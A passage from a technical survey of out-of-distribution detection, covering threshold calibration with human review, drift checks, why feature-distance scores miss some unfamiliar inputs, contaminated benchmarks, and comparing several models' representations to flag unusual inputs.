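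Reviewers' decisions can also improve the detector. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), people label every flagged input and a small random share of the accepted ones. Without the random share, reviewers would never see the anomalies the detector misses. If people check one accepted input in 20, each anomaly they find there counts as 20 in the estimate of the miss rate. The method then sets the threshold to keep that rate below a chosen limit. Yamada and colleagues also update the score itself. Their guarantee uses only labels collected after the latest update, because calibration data must be separate from fitting data. When the kind of OOD input changes, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the system adapts.

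This approach needs a reasonable number of anomalies. In the million-input example, the detector accepts about 950,000 inputs, of which 18 are anomalies. Checking a random 1% of the accepted inputs would take about 9,500 reviews and most likely find none of the 18.

The last option is to add false alarms to the reference data so that similar inputs pass in future. This helps if they belong to a new but harmless kind of input, which can then have its own cluster. But if a reviewer mistakes an anomaly for a false alarm, the detector may accept similar anomalies later, and adding only flagged cases distorts the threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration scores lie above the threshold, and the operator adds 50 reviewed false alarms to the set. Now 100 of 1,050 scores lie above the old threshold, about twice the proportion among real normal inputs. A new threshold that flags 5% of this set will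 flag only about 2.6% of real normal inputs and will miss more anomalies. Reviewed false alarms can safely extend the clusters, but the threshold should come from a separate random sample of normal inputs.

### When normal use changes

All these guarantees assume that new normal inputs resemble the calibration set. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that the guarantee for its two-armed robot's failure detector does not strictly hold once the surroundings, operators or hardware wear change. Whoever runs a detector can test the assumption by computing p-values for recent inputs that people have confirmed as normal. About 5% should be below 0.05, 10% below 0.1, and so on. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) found that known background events failed this check when the calibration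 events came from a neighbouring region of the data. When the calibration events came from the same region, 4.5% of the p-values fell below 0.05.

A running version of this check keeps a total that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for each new p-value. With the factor $\tfrac12 p^{-1/2}$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If normal use has not changed, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. An isolated anomaly barely affects it, but a long run of low p-values makes it grow quickly. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that the 1% limit holds only if each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, which a single fixed calibration set does not ensure.

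The right repair depends on what has changed. If only the mix of familiar inputs has changed, the operator can reweight the calibration scores. For example, when French rises from 10% to 30% of normal traffic, each French example gets a weight of 3 and every other example a weight of $70/90\approx0.78$. Reweighting cannot help with a language missing from the calibration set. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a change to the monitored agent lowered the AUROC, and new reference data restored it, which a new threshold alone could not have done.

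Automating the repair by letting the threshold adjust itself can hide a lasting fault. A common rule is $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(e_t-\alpha)$, where $e_t$ is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet input lowers it slightly, which keeps the alarm rate near $\alpha$. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, proves that a permanent rise of $\delta$ in the scores causes only about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms in total. With $\delta=2$ and $\eta=0.01$, the monitor raises about 200 extra alarms and then returns to its usual rate, although the fault is still there. A slow fault is even harder to notice. If scores rise by 0.00001 per input, the alarm rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%, while the scores climb by 10 over a million inputs. An attacker who can submit many inputs could exploit the same weakness.

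A more sophisticated rule would not remove this limit. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless drift of up to $v$ per step in either direction. If a fault raises scores by $2v$ per step while harmless drift lowers them by $v$, the scores are the same as under harmless upward drift of $v$ per step. To tell the two cases apart, the operator needs information other than the scores, such as human labels for a random sample of inputs.

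## What distance from the training data cannot reveal

A well-calibrated threshold controls the rate of false alarms, but it cannot catch an unusual input that scores no higher than normal ones. Li and colleagues argue that a detector built on a classifier's features is bound to miss some inputs in this way. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart. It gives the network no reason to learn features that separate those classes from anything else.
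2. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce the same features as a familiar one, and then no score computed from those features can tell the two apart.
3. Even when the features differ, the difference may lie in only a few directions. Which directions matter depends on the unfamiliar inputs, so normal data alone cannot identify them.
4. A distance score therefore measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while the operator wants to know whether the input came from a different source. An input can be far away and normal, or close and unfamiliar.

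The first step is weaker than it may sound, because classifiers pick up many features that they do not strictly need. These extra features are why distance scores work as well as they do on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a stronger version of this step, that the features of a classifier trained on a single domain, such as X-rays, end up with no information about that domain. But the proof assumes that training discards everything the labels do not require, and real networks discard only some of it.

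By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is OOD rises with the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x\mid\text{normal})$. A detector fitted to normal data estimates only the denominator. That would be enough if OOD inputs were spread evenly over the feature space, because the numerator would be constant and a lower density of normal data would always mean a higher probability of OOD. Sun and colleagues' proof for nearest neighbours relied on a similar assumption. Without it, an accurate model of the normal data can be worse at detecting OOD inputs than an inaccurate one.

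Li and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension. Normal inputs have a mean of 0, OOD inputs have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from the true normal mean gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring them by their distance from a point far to the left gives 0.92, because this ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie. If the OOD mean were −2, the second score's AUROC would fall to 0.08 while the first's would stay at 0.86, so the better score depends on where the OOD inputs lie.

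### When the features overlap

The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is the clearest case of the second step. The Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Poor training does not explain this failure, because the network was about 95% accurate on its own three classes. But a network that has to distinguish a thousand classes will need many more features than one that distinguishes three.

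To measure how much overlap remains in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both normal and OOD images and then sorts new images from the same two sources. A deployed detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle's performance estimates the best that any feature-based method could do. They count the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error.

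The hardest test used ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) selected the images by hand to show new objects in the same photographic style as ImageNet. With ImageNet as the normal data, the oracle could not cleanly separate the two sets in any of four ordinary classifiers. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the irreducible error was still above 5%.

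The oracle is not a strict bound. It can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, so if OOD inputs surrounded a normal cluster, it would do badly even though a distance score would do well. A more flexible oracle might therefore give a lower estimate of the irreducible error. The oracle also uses only the penultimate layer, and an earlier layer may preserve differences that the penultimate layer loses.

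### When the difference is drowned out

A distance score can also miss unfamiliar inputs whose features differ clearly from those of normal inputs, because ordinary variation in many directions can hide a large displacement in one. Suppose normal inputs follow a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, and a group of unfamiliar inputs is displaced by five standard deviations in a single direction. The displacement adds an average of only 25 to the squared distance, which averages 1,000 for normal inputs with a standard deviation of about 45.

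The table shows what share of these inputs a detector would catch with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Directions included in the distance | Unfamiliar inputs caught |
|---|---|
| Only the informative direction | 99.9% |
| 32 directions, including the informative one | 80% |
| All 1,000 directions | 14% |
| 32 directions, without the informative one | 5% |

Using all 1,000 directions, the detector would need a displacement of about 12.6 standard deviations to catch 95% of the inputs. Dropping uninformative directions improves detection a great deal, but the detector does no better than chance if the informative one is dropped.

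Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They kept only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which normal and OOD images together varied most, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across the four classifiers. In the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

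The improvement did not carry over to other OOD data. In the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD considerably worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which reweight directions using only normal data, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar gap in a different kind of representation. It describes each input by 77 numbers that measure how a network's features react when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 tests with images, documents and text, a linear classifier trained on inputs labeled as normal or OOD separated the two with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector fitted to normal data alone matched it.

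These results support the third step, but normal data can still help researchers choose which directions to drop. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions in which the training features varied most, without using any OOD images. In convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, but the score still wasn't among the best. The 10 points that Li and colleagues gained with knowledge of the test data are best read as an upper limit on what a better choice of directions could add.

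### The best score depends on the anomaly

If the informative directions depend on the unusual inputs, the best detector should too. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, tested this with BROAD, a benchmark of twelve datasets that covers five types of shift away from ImageNet:

- New classes, the usual test.
- Adversarial images, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues altered to fool a classifier but not to evade a detector.
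- Synthetic images of ImageNet classes, made with two image generators.
- Photographs with strong blur, noise, snow or brightness.
- Photographs that prominently show two or more ImageNet classes, so that no single label is correct.

The table gives AUROCs for a vision transformer. For the last column, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined eight scores by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the scores of normal images.

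| Type of shift | Highest class probability | ViM | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, all layers | Eight scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial images | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic images | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Corruptions | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Several classes at once | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

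The last-layer Mahalanobis score is nearly perfect at detecting new classes but mediocre on synthetic images and images with several classes. Averaging the Mahalanobis distance over all layers works much better for corrupted and adversarial images. But its AUROC of 0.26 on images with several classes means it usually ranks them as more normal than ordinary ImageNet photographs. A photograph of a dog beside a cat contains nothing unfamiliar, so we have little reason to expect it to be far from the training data. The classifier's uncertainty is a better signal for such images.

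The ranking also changes with the model. Averaged over the five types, the last-layer Mahalanobis score was the best single score on the transformer but the third worst of 17 on a ResNet-50. Combining scores made the results more even and raised the best average from 0.78 to 0.84 on the transformer and from 0.72 to 0.74 on the ResNet-50. The combination needs no OOD examples, but it can only use what its component scores respond to.

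Even when a benchmark tests only one type of shift, such as new classes, a detector can do well partly because the new photographs came from a different website or camera. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared new classes from ImageNet-OOD with drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar ImageNet classes. They matched the two groups to be about equally far from ImageNet in the features of a separately trained network. Recent detectors, including ViM, still responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the predicted label unchanged but made ViM rate the image as much more unusual. Across nine scores and 13 networks, recent methods did little better than using the highest class probability at finding new classes in ImageNet-OOD.

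How a network is trained affects detection even when its architecture and training data stay the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, and no detector was best for every recipe. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the original ResNet-50 recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that reach higher accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images.

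Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied more factors, testing 22 scores on four training datasets with a convolutional network trained in three ways and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They replaced the usual near and far OOD groups with three groups based on distances in CLIP's features. The same house-number images fell in the middle group when the training set was CIFAR-10 but in the far group when it was TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for best on far OOD images under the two-group division, but with three groups, one score was best in the middle group and two others were best in the far group.

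Choosing scores from measurements of neural collapse worked across two kinds of convolutional network, but it does not extend to every model. On 47 ImageNet models, the shortlists of scores it produced did about as well as random shortlists of the same size. Operators whose model is not closely related to one already studied will need to run their own tests.

### Test sets that contain familiar objects

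Tests of OOD detectors need OOD images that contain no objects from the training classes. *In or Out?* checked 400 random images from each of twelve OOD test sets for ImageNet and counted how many showed an object from an ImageNet class. The share was 59.5% in Places, a collection of scenes, and 57.0% in Species, a collection of living things. It was 25.6% in Textures and 2.5% in a set of plants from iNaturalist. Some source classes were ImageNet classes under another name, such as "hayfield" for "hay". Other images had an ImageNet object in the background.

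When an OOD test set contains normal images, a detector that correctly accepts them gets a higher measured false positive rate (FPR). If 57% of the test set is really normal, a perfect detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images has a measured FPR of $0.57\times0.95\approx54\%$. Two detectors that accept 20% and 40% of the true OOD images would have measured FPRs of 63% and 71%, so contamination shrinks a gap of 20 points to less than 9. When *In or Out?* removed the familiar objects from its Species sample, the measured FPR fell by 26 points for the highest class probability and by 33 points for the Mahalanobis score.

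Out-of-distribution test images that also contain objects from the training classes can favour the weaker model. One photograph showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of some oranges, and ImageNet does have a class for oranges. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and this counted as a miss. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but because its confidence was low, the result counted as a successful detection.

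This problem affects one of Li and colleagues' own examples. *In or Out?* notes that the "striped" images in Textures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores could not separate the striped images from normal ones and took this as evidence of misplaced confidence, but some of that confidence was correct. Their results on ImageNet-OOD do not have this weakness, because Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed familiar objects from that dataset by hand.

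The reverse mistake is to leave the supposedly unfamiliar class in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a test of a document classifier that treated memos as OOD, even though both the network's training data and the detector's reference data contained memos. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. Removing memos from both datasets and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911. When a test contains this mistake, a classifier trained with the correct labels separates the normal and supposedly OOD inputs almost perfectly, while every detector fitted to normal data does badly. A check for this pattern flagged 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated tests and one of 32 clean ones. It also flagged one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard but not contaminated.

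Clean test sets can still give very different results. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show no ImageNet class. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original annotators had labelled an electric ray. An EVA-02 network, using the best of 21 scores for each test set, had an FPR of 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on these images. The lowest FPR on them among eight classifiers was 64.4%, from a classifier trained on top of DINOv3.

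These are unusually hard cases, because every image had fooled a human annotator. They also came from the same collection process as the normal images, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. ImageNet's training set presumably contains similar mistakes, and if so, the classifiers have learned to treat some fish like these as rays. The images are arguably in-distribution if OOD means data from a different source, and only their content falls outside the label set.

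### Broader training and known outliers

One reply to Li and colleagues is to use features learned without the labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested 59 combinations of pre-trained networks and detection tasks, in images and language, without changing the networks or using class labels. One of its two detectors fits a single Gaussian to all the normal features, and the other trains a small diffusion model to learn what the features around each point normally look like. With DINOv3 features, the diffusion-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, close to the results of networks fine-tuned with labels. In the strongest networks, the Gaussian detector was nearly as good as the diffusion-based one.

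*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that DINOv2 detects OOD inputs well without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets, as expected from the first step of the argument.

These results are good evidence that the overlap between cats and dogs comes from narrow training, not from a limit of neural networks in general. They are weaker evidence about inputs that are new to the network itself, because DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images, which surely included many of the kinds of object used as OOD data in these tests. Li and colleagues saw the effect of such exposure in networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. These networks did markedly better on ImageNet-OOD than expected from their accuracy. Prior exposure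 is no drawback for an operator who only wants to flag inputs outside a narrow task, but the DINOv3 results don't show that the detector would notice a kind of object the network had never seen.

Uninformative directions are still a problem in larger networks. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of increasing size and found that the best practical score stayed below the oracle at every size. The high error rates of DINOv3 on mislabelled ImageNet images, and of DINOv2 on withheld classes within a single domain, also suggest that the problem persists in larger networks.

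Another approach is to give the detector examples of outliers, so that it can estimate how likely an input is among outliers, which is the missing term in the Bayes' rule ratio. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that such examples can improve the boundary between normal and OOD inputs, but that examples fully representing the OOD inputs met in use are hard to find. The usual substitute is a large and varied collection, such as general web text.

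Li and colleagues tested how far training on known outliers generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an "unseen" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unseen class, since they resemble cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a large set of outlier images. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, and accuracy on altered or differently sourced images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. Known outliers are therefore worth using when the operator can predict the kind of anomaly and also tests accuracy on shifted inputs.

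Networks like CLIP can also help find outliers by comparing an image with the names of the ImageNet classes and with a second list of names for other things. The score is the ImageNet names' share of the image's total similarity to both lists, and a low share suggests an outlier. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight such networks with several second lists on their 655 images.

| Names for outliers | Average FPR at 95% |
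|---|---|
| None (best other score for each network) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike any ImageNet class | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the classes, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the 655 images' contents | 13.8% |

The method in the last row requires knowing the answers in advance, so it can't be used as a detector. But its result shows that these networks' features already distinguish most of the unfamiliar images from ImageNet classes, and that the main obstacle is not knowing which differences to look for. Using names from the language model requires no example images and lowered the error rate more than any change of score did, but more than half of the unfamiliar images were still classified as normal.

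## Comparing how several models represent the same input

Li and colleagues' argument concerns the features of a single network. Another network may have learned different features, so comparing the two might expose inputs that neither flags by itself. If well-trained models represent familiar inputs alike (representational convergence), an input they represent differently could be unfamiliar.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

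*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks with different designs, training tasks and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners know real objects only by their shadows; in this analogy, images and text are two such shadows. Under this hypothesis, if a vision model places photographs of apples near photographs of oranges, a language model should place the two words near each other too. One of the paper's arguments is that the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations can solve them all.

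"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did well on a broad range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from one another. This complicates anomaly detection, because two models may represent an input differently when one of them is weak, even if the input is ordinary.

### Neighbour overlap for one input

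Two models' features cannot be compared one by one, because the models may have different numbers of features and the seventh feature of one has no particular relation to the seventh of another. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, proved that an input's representations can differ by any amount between models even when every classifier built on them gives the same answer. For example, rotating a feature space moves every point but loses no information.

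Researchers therefore often compare neighbours. Both models process the same $n$ reference inputs, and $N_A(x)$ and $N_B(x)$ are the sets of the $k$ reference inputs nearest to $x$ in each. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

$$o(x)=\frac{|N_A(x)\cap N_B(x)|}{k}.$$

Suppose $k=5$, the reference set contains 1,000 photographs, and the new input is a photograph of a fox. Its nearest neighbours are photographs 12, 85, 301, 440 and 717 in model A, and 85, 130, 440, 717 and 902 in model B. Three appear in both lists, so the overlap is $3/5=0.6$. Two sets of five chosen at random would have an average overlap of $5/1{,}000=0.005$.

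With $k=5$, the overlap can take only six values, so it is hard to set a threshold. If 8% of normal inputs have no shared neighbours, a detector that flags low overlap must flag at least those 8% or nothing.

The overlap also depends on how densely the reference set covers the inputs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared a vision model's neighbours for an image with a language model's neighbours for its caption. With $k=10$, the average overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 reference pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small set, both models may pick the same car because it is the only one. In a large set, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between models for the same type of data stayed stable as the reference set grew. A detector for images should therefore compare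 image models with each other, and it needs a new threshold whenever its reference set changes.

### What survives calibration

Averaging the overlap over many inputs gives a local measure of how similar two models are. Global measures compare the whole arrangement of points. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' representations of the same $n$ inputs, one input per row, with each feature's average subtracted, then

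$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two large models can have a high CKA by chance. For $n$ inputs and two unrelated sets of $d$ random features, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.8 with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 features. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

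The correction repeatedly shuffles the captions, so that each image is paired with a random one, and recomputes the score each time. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, a raw score $s$ has a calibrated score of $\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},0\right)$. For example, a raw score of 0.85 with $\tau=0.80$ becomes 0.25. When the reported score is the highest across many layers, each shuffled score must also be the highest across those layers.

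Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced that correlation to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Even the distances between nearby inputs did not match, so they propose an "Aristotelian" revision of the hypothesis, in which models converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

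The revision is still in dispute. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that alignment is still linked to capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that representations would match globally, up to a rotation, under ideal conditions. Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving agreement is local, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set. They think it reflects broad categories. If so, two models may both group an image with other birds without sharing any finer structure that would reveal a new species.

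### More agreement on unfamiliar inputs

The most direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar inputs comes from chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) examines 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some process 3D atomic positions, others process text strings that encode molecules or proteins, and a few are general language models. The researchers sampled 50,000 structures from each dataset and recorded the last hidden layer's output.

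OMat24, a collection of inorganic materials, served as the familiar data because most of the models that use atomic positions had trained on it. OMol25, a collection of molecules that are often large and complex, served as the unfamiliar data. These labels are approximate, since several of the models had trained on other materials data instead, and the two UMA models had trained on both collections.

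Three of their measures matter here:

- The local one resembles CKA but counts a pair of structures only if the second is among the first's 25 nearest neighbours in both models.
- Distance correlation is global. It compares the distances between all pairs of structures in one model with the corresponding distances in the other.
- Information imbalance takes each structure's nearest neighbour in one model and finds that neighbour's rank in the other. The average rank, multiplied by $2/n$, is near 0 if one model's neighbours are also close in the other and near 1 if the two are unrelated.

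On the familiar materials, the better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. Weak models' representations had little in common, even with each other. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations agreed more than on the familiar materials when compared by information imbalance and distance correlation, and less when compared by the local measure. This disagreement between measures is surprising because, for small molecules in another dataset, pairs of models that agreed locally also tended to agree globally.

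Edamadaka and colleagues explain the global agreement by saying that the models collapse onto a low-information representation. The models lack features for the details of the unfamiliar molecules, so they share the few coarse distinctions that remain. This resembles the way predictions drift towards a constant, except that the representations still preserve some differences between inputs.

Two models can agree on the overall arrangement of inputs but disagree about which inputs are closest to each other. As a simplified example, suppose 50,000 molecules are spread evenly in size from 0 to 100, and each model represents a molecule only by its size plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The models' values have a correlation above 0.999. A molecule's nearest neighbour in one model ranks about 160th in the other, which gives an information imbalance of only 0.006.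 But there are about 500 molecules per unit of size, so the errors thoroughly reorder close neighbours, and the models share only about 10% of a molecule's 25 nearest neighbours.

On familiar materials, models resembled others trained on the same data. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to an EqV2 model trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on different data. On the unfamiliar molecules, models resembled others with the same architecture instead. Two models may therefore represent an unfamiliar input similarly because they share an architecture.

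Treating disagreement between models as the sign of an out-of-distribution input would therefore cause two kinds of error with a global measure. It would flag familiar materials on which weak models disagree, and accept unfamiliar molecules that all the models represent in the same impoverished way. With a local measure, disagreement does go with unfamiliar inputs in this study, but it is doubtful that it always would.

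*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found the opposite local result in language models. It gave 14 models 800 reasoning problems and compared the problems that at most four models solved with those that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was higher on the hard problems (0.645) than on the easy ones (0.584), and so was CKA (0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones). In mathematics, however, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Hard problems are not necessarily unfamiliar. With only about 200 problems per group, chance can also inflate CKA considerably, though it affects neighbour overlap much less. Untrained networks had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so similar architectures can produce agreement without any learning.

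### Two small experiments on images

A forum post, *Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Beyond In-Distribution Data*, repeats part of Huh and colleagues' analysis with image classifiers on ImageNet-O, whose images lie outside ImageNet's classes. The correlations between alignment scores remained high on ImageNet-O but were much lower on randomly generated images. The post does not explain how it computed the correlations, but they appear to compare different measures of alignment. If so, a high correlation means that the measures rank the models similarly, and the models themselves could still disagree. If the correlations instead reflect agreement between models, the results would suggest that agreement persists on realistic new objects and drops only on noise, which is rarely hard to detect. The experiment used one set of unfamiliar photographs and gave no scores for single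 images.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, examined coherence within a network rather than agreement between networks. They averaged the activations for 100 images of a concept and rescaled the result to sum to 1, giving a "blueprint" $Q$. For an image with rescaled activations $P$, the divergence $\sum_j P_j\ln(P_j/Q_j)$ is zero if $P$ and $Q$ match and grows as they differ.

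In both ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, images of cats, dogs and cars stayed fairly close to the blueprints for those concepts. Microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian art form of floral and geometric patterns, varied much more around theirs. Only two unfamiliar concepts were tested, so the difference may reflect how varied those images are rather than their unfamiliarity. A detector would also need examples of rangoli before it could build a blueprint for it. A test on road photographs is closer to how a detector would work. Photographs of Turkish roads diverged more from a blueprint of Indian roads than new photographs of Indian roads did. But images of standing cats fitted a blueprint of sleeping cats as well as images of sleeping cats did.

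### From whole datasets to single inputs

CKA, distance correlation and information imbalance describe a whole dataset, so they cannot identify which inputs are unusual. Neighbour overlap gives each input a score, but that score can be a poor detector even when its average differs clearly between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the overlap averages 0.6 on familiar inputs and 0.5 on unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. With 1,000 inputs in each group, the gap is about 11 times its standard error, but the AUROC is only 0.64 if the scores are normally distributed.

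The averages may also differ for reasons unrelated to familiarity. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) notes that models that look similar on one dataset need not look similar on another. Edamadaka and colleagues also searched for each molecule's neighbours among other molecules from the same unfamiliar collection. A detector can search only familiar inputs, so their local result doesn't directly predict how well a detector would do.

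#### Neighbourhood consistency

Park and colleagues score individual inputs by comparing several encoders, networks whose representations serve as input for later tasks. They find an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in each encoder. For every pair of encoders, they can divide the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. For the fox, the lists share three of seven neighbours, which gives 0.43. They average this ratio over all pairs to measure the input's neighbourhood consistency, and rank inputs by the result.

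The score is meant to predict reliability, or how well later classifiers will handle the input. It relies on anchors, which are neighbours that stay close to the input in every encoder. Suppose the input is never further than $\epsilon$ from an anchor, a later task's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the outputs for the anchor have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across encoders. Park and colleagues proved that the standard deviation for the input is then at most $\sqrt2L\epsilon+\sigma$. With $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the limit is about 0.19.

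They tested the score with ten encoders at a time, 5,000 reference images and $k=100$. The table compares the ranking of images by score with their ranking by how certain the later classifiers' predictions were. It gives Kendall's $\tau$, the share of image pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo are methods for training encoders without labels.

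| Encoders and test images | Neighbourhood consistency | Distance to nearest neighbour | Length of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| BYOL ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.32 | −0.31 | 0.20 |
| MoCo ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 trained on TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The score is steadier than distance, whose correlation sometimes has the wrong sign, but these correlations are modest. A $\tau$ of 0.39 means that about 69% of pairs are in the right order. In the last row, where the test images come from a different dataset, representation length does slightly better than the score. Park and colleagues suggest this is because length identifies out-of-distribution inputs well.

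They also stress that reliability differs from familiarity. They proved that, if the reference inputs are reliable, an input with no consistent neighbour must either be far from the reference set in every encoder or receive inconsistent predictions, but a low score doesn't show which. A high score doesn't guarantee familiarity either, because the practical version of the method uses the 100 nearest neighbours however far away they are. For example, an unknown animal scores high if every encoder places it far from the training data but nearest to the same cats. Adding a distance score would detect that animal, but would miss dogs whose representations fall among the cats in every encoder.

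Low overlap may also come from the choice of encoders. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) proved that differences between training objectives limit the overlap an input can reach, however long training continues. They choose models to combine by multiplying a pair's average overlap by an estimate of the limit for its training methods. Across 72 vision-language pairings, this score had correlations with success of 0.90 and 0.91 on two datasets, compared with 0.84 for overlap alone on the first. This is good evidence for overlap as a property of model pairs, but it doesn't show that overlap can identify unfamiliar inputs. Park and colleagues' correlations don't settle this either. A direct test would measure the AUROC of overlap on near and far OOD inputs and compare it with a distance score from each encoder.

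#### Ensemble disagreement

An older method compares predictions instead of representations. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, for instance from different random starting weights. If member $m$ of $M$ classifiers gives the class probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is their average, a common disagreement score is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m),$$

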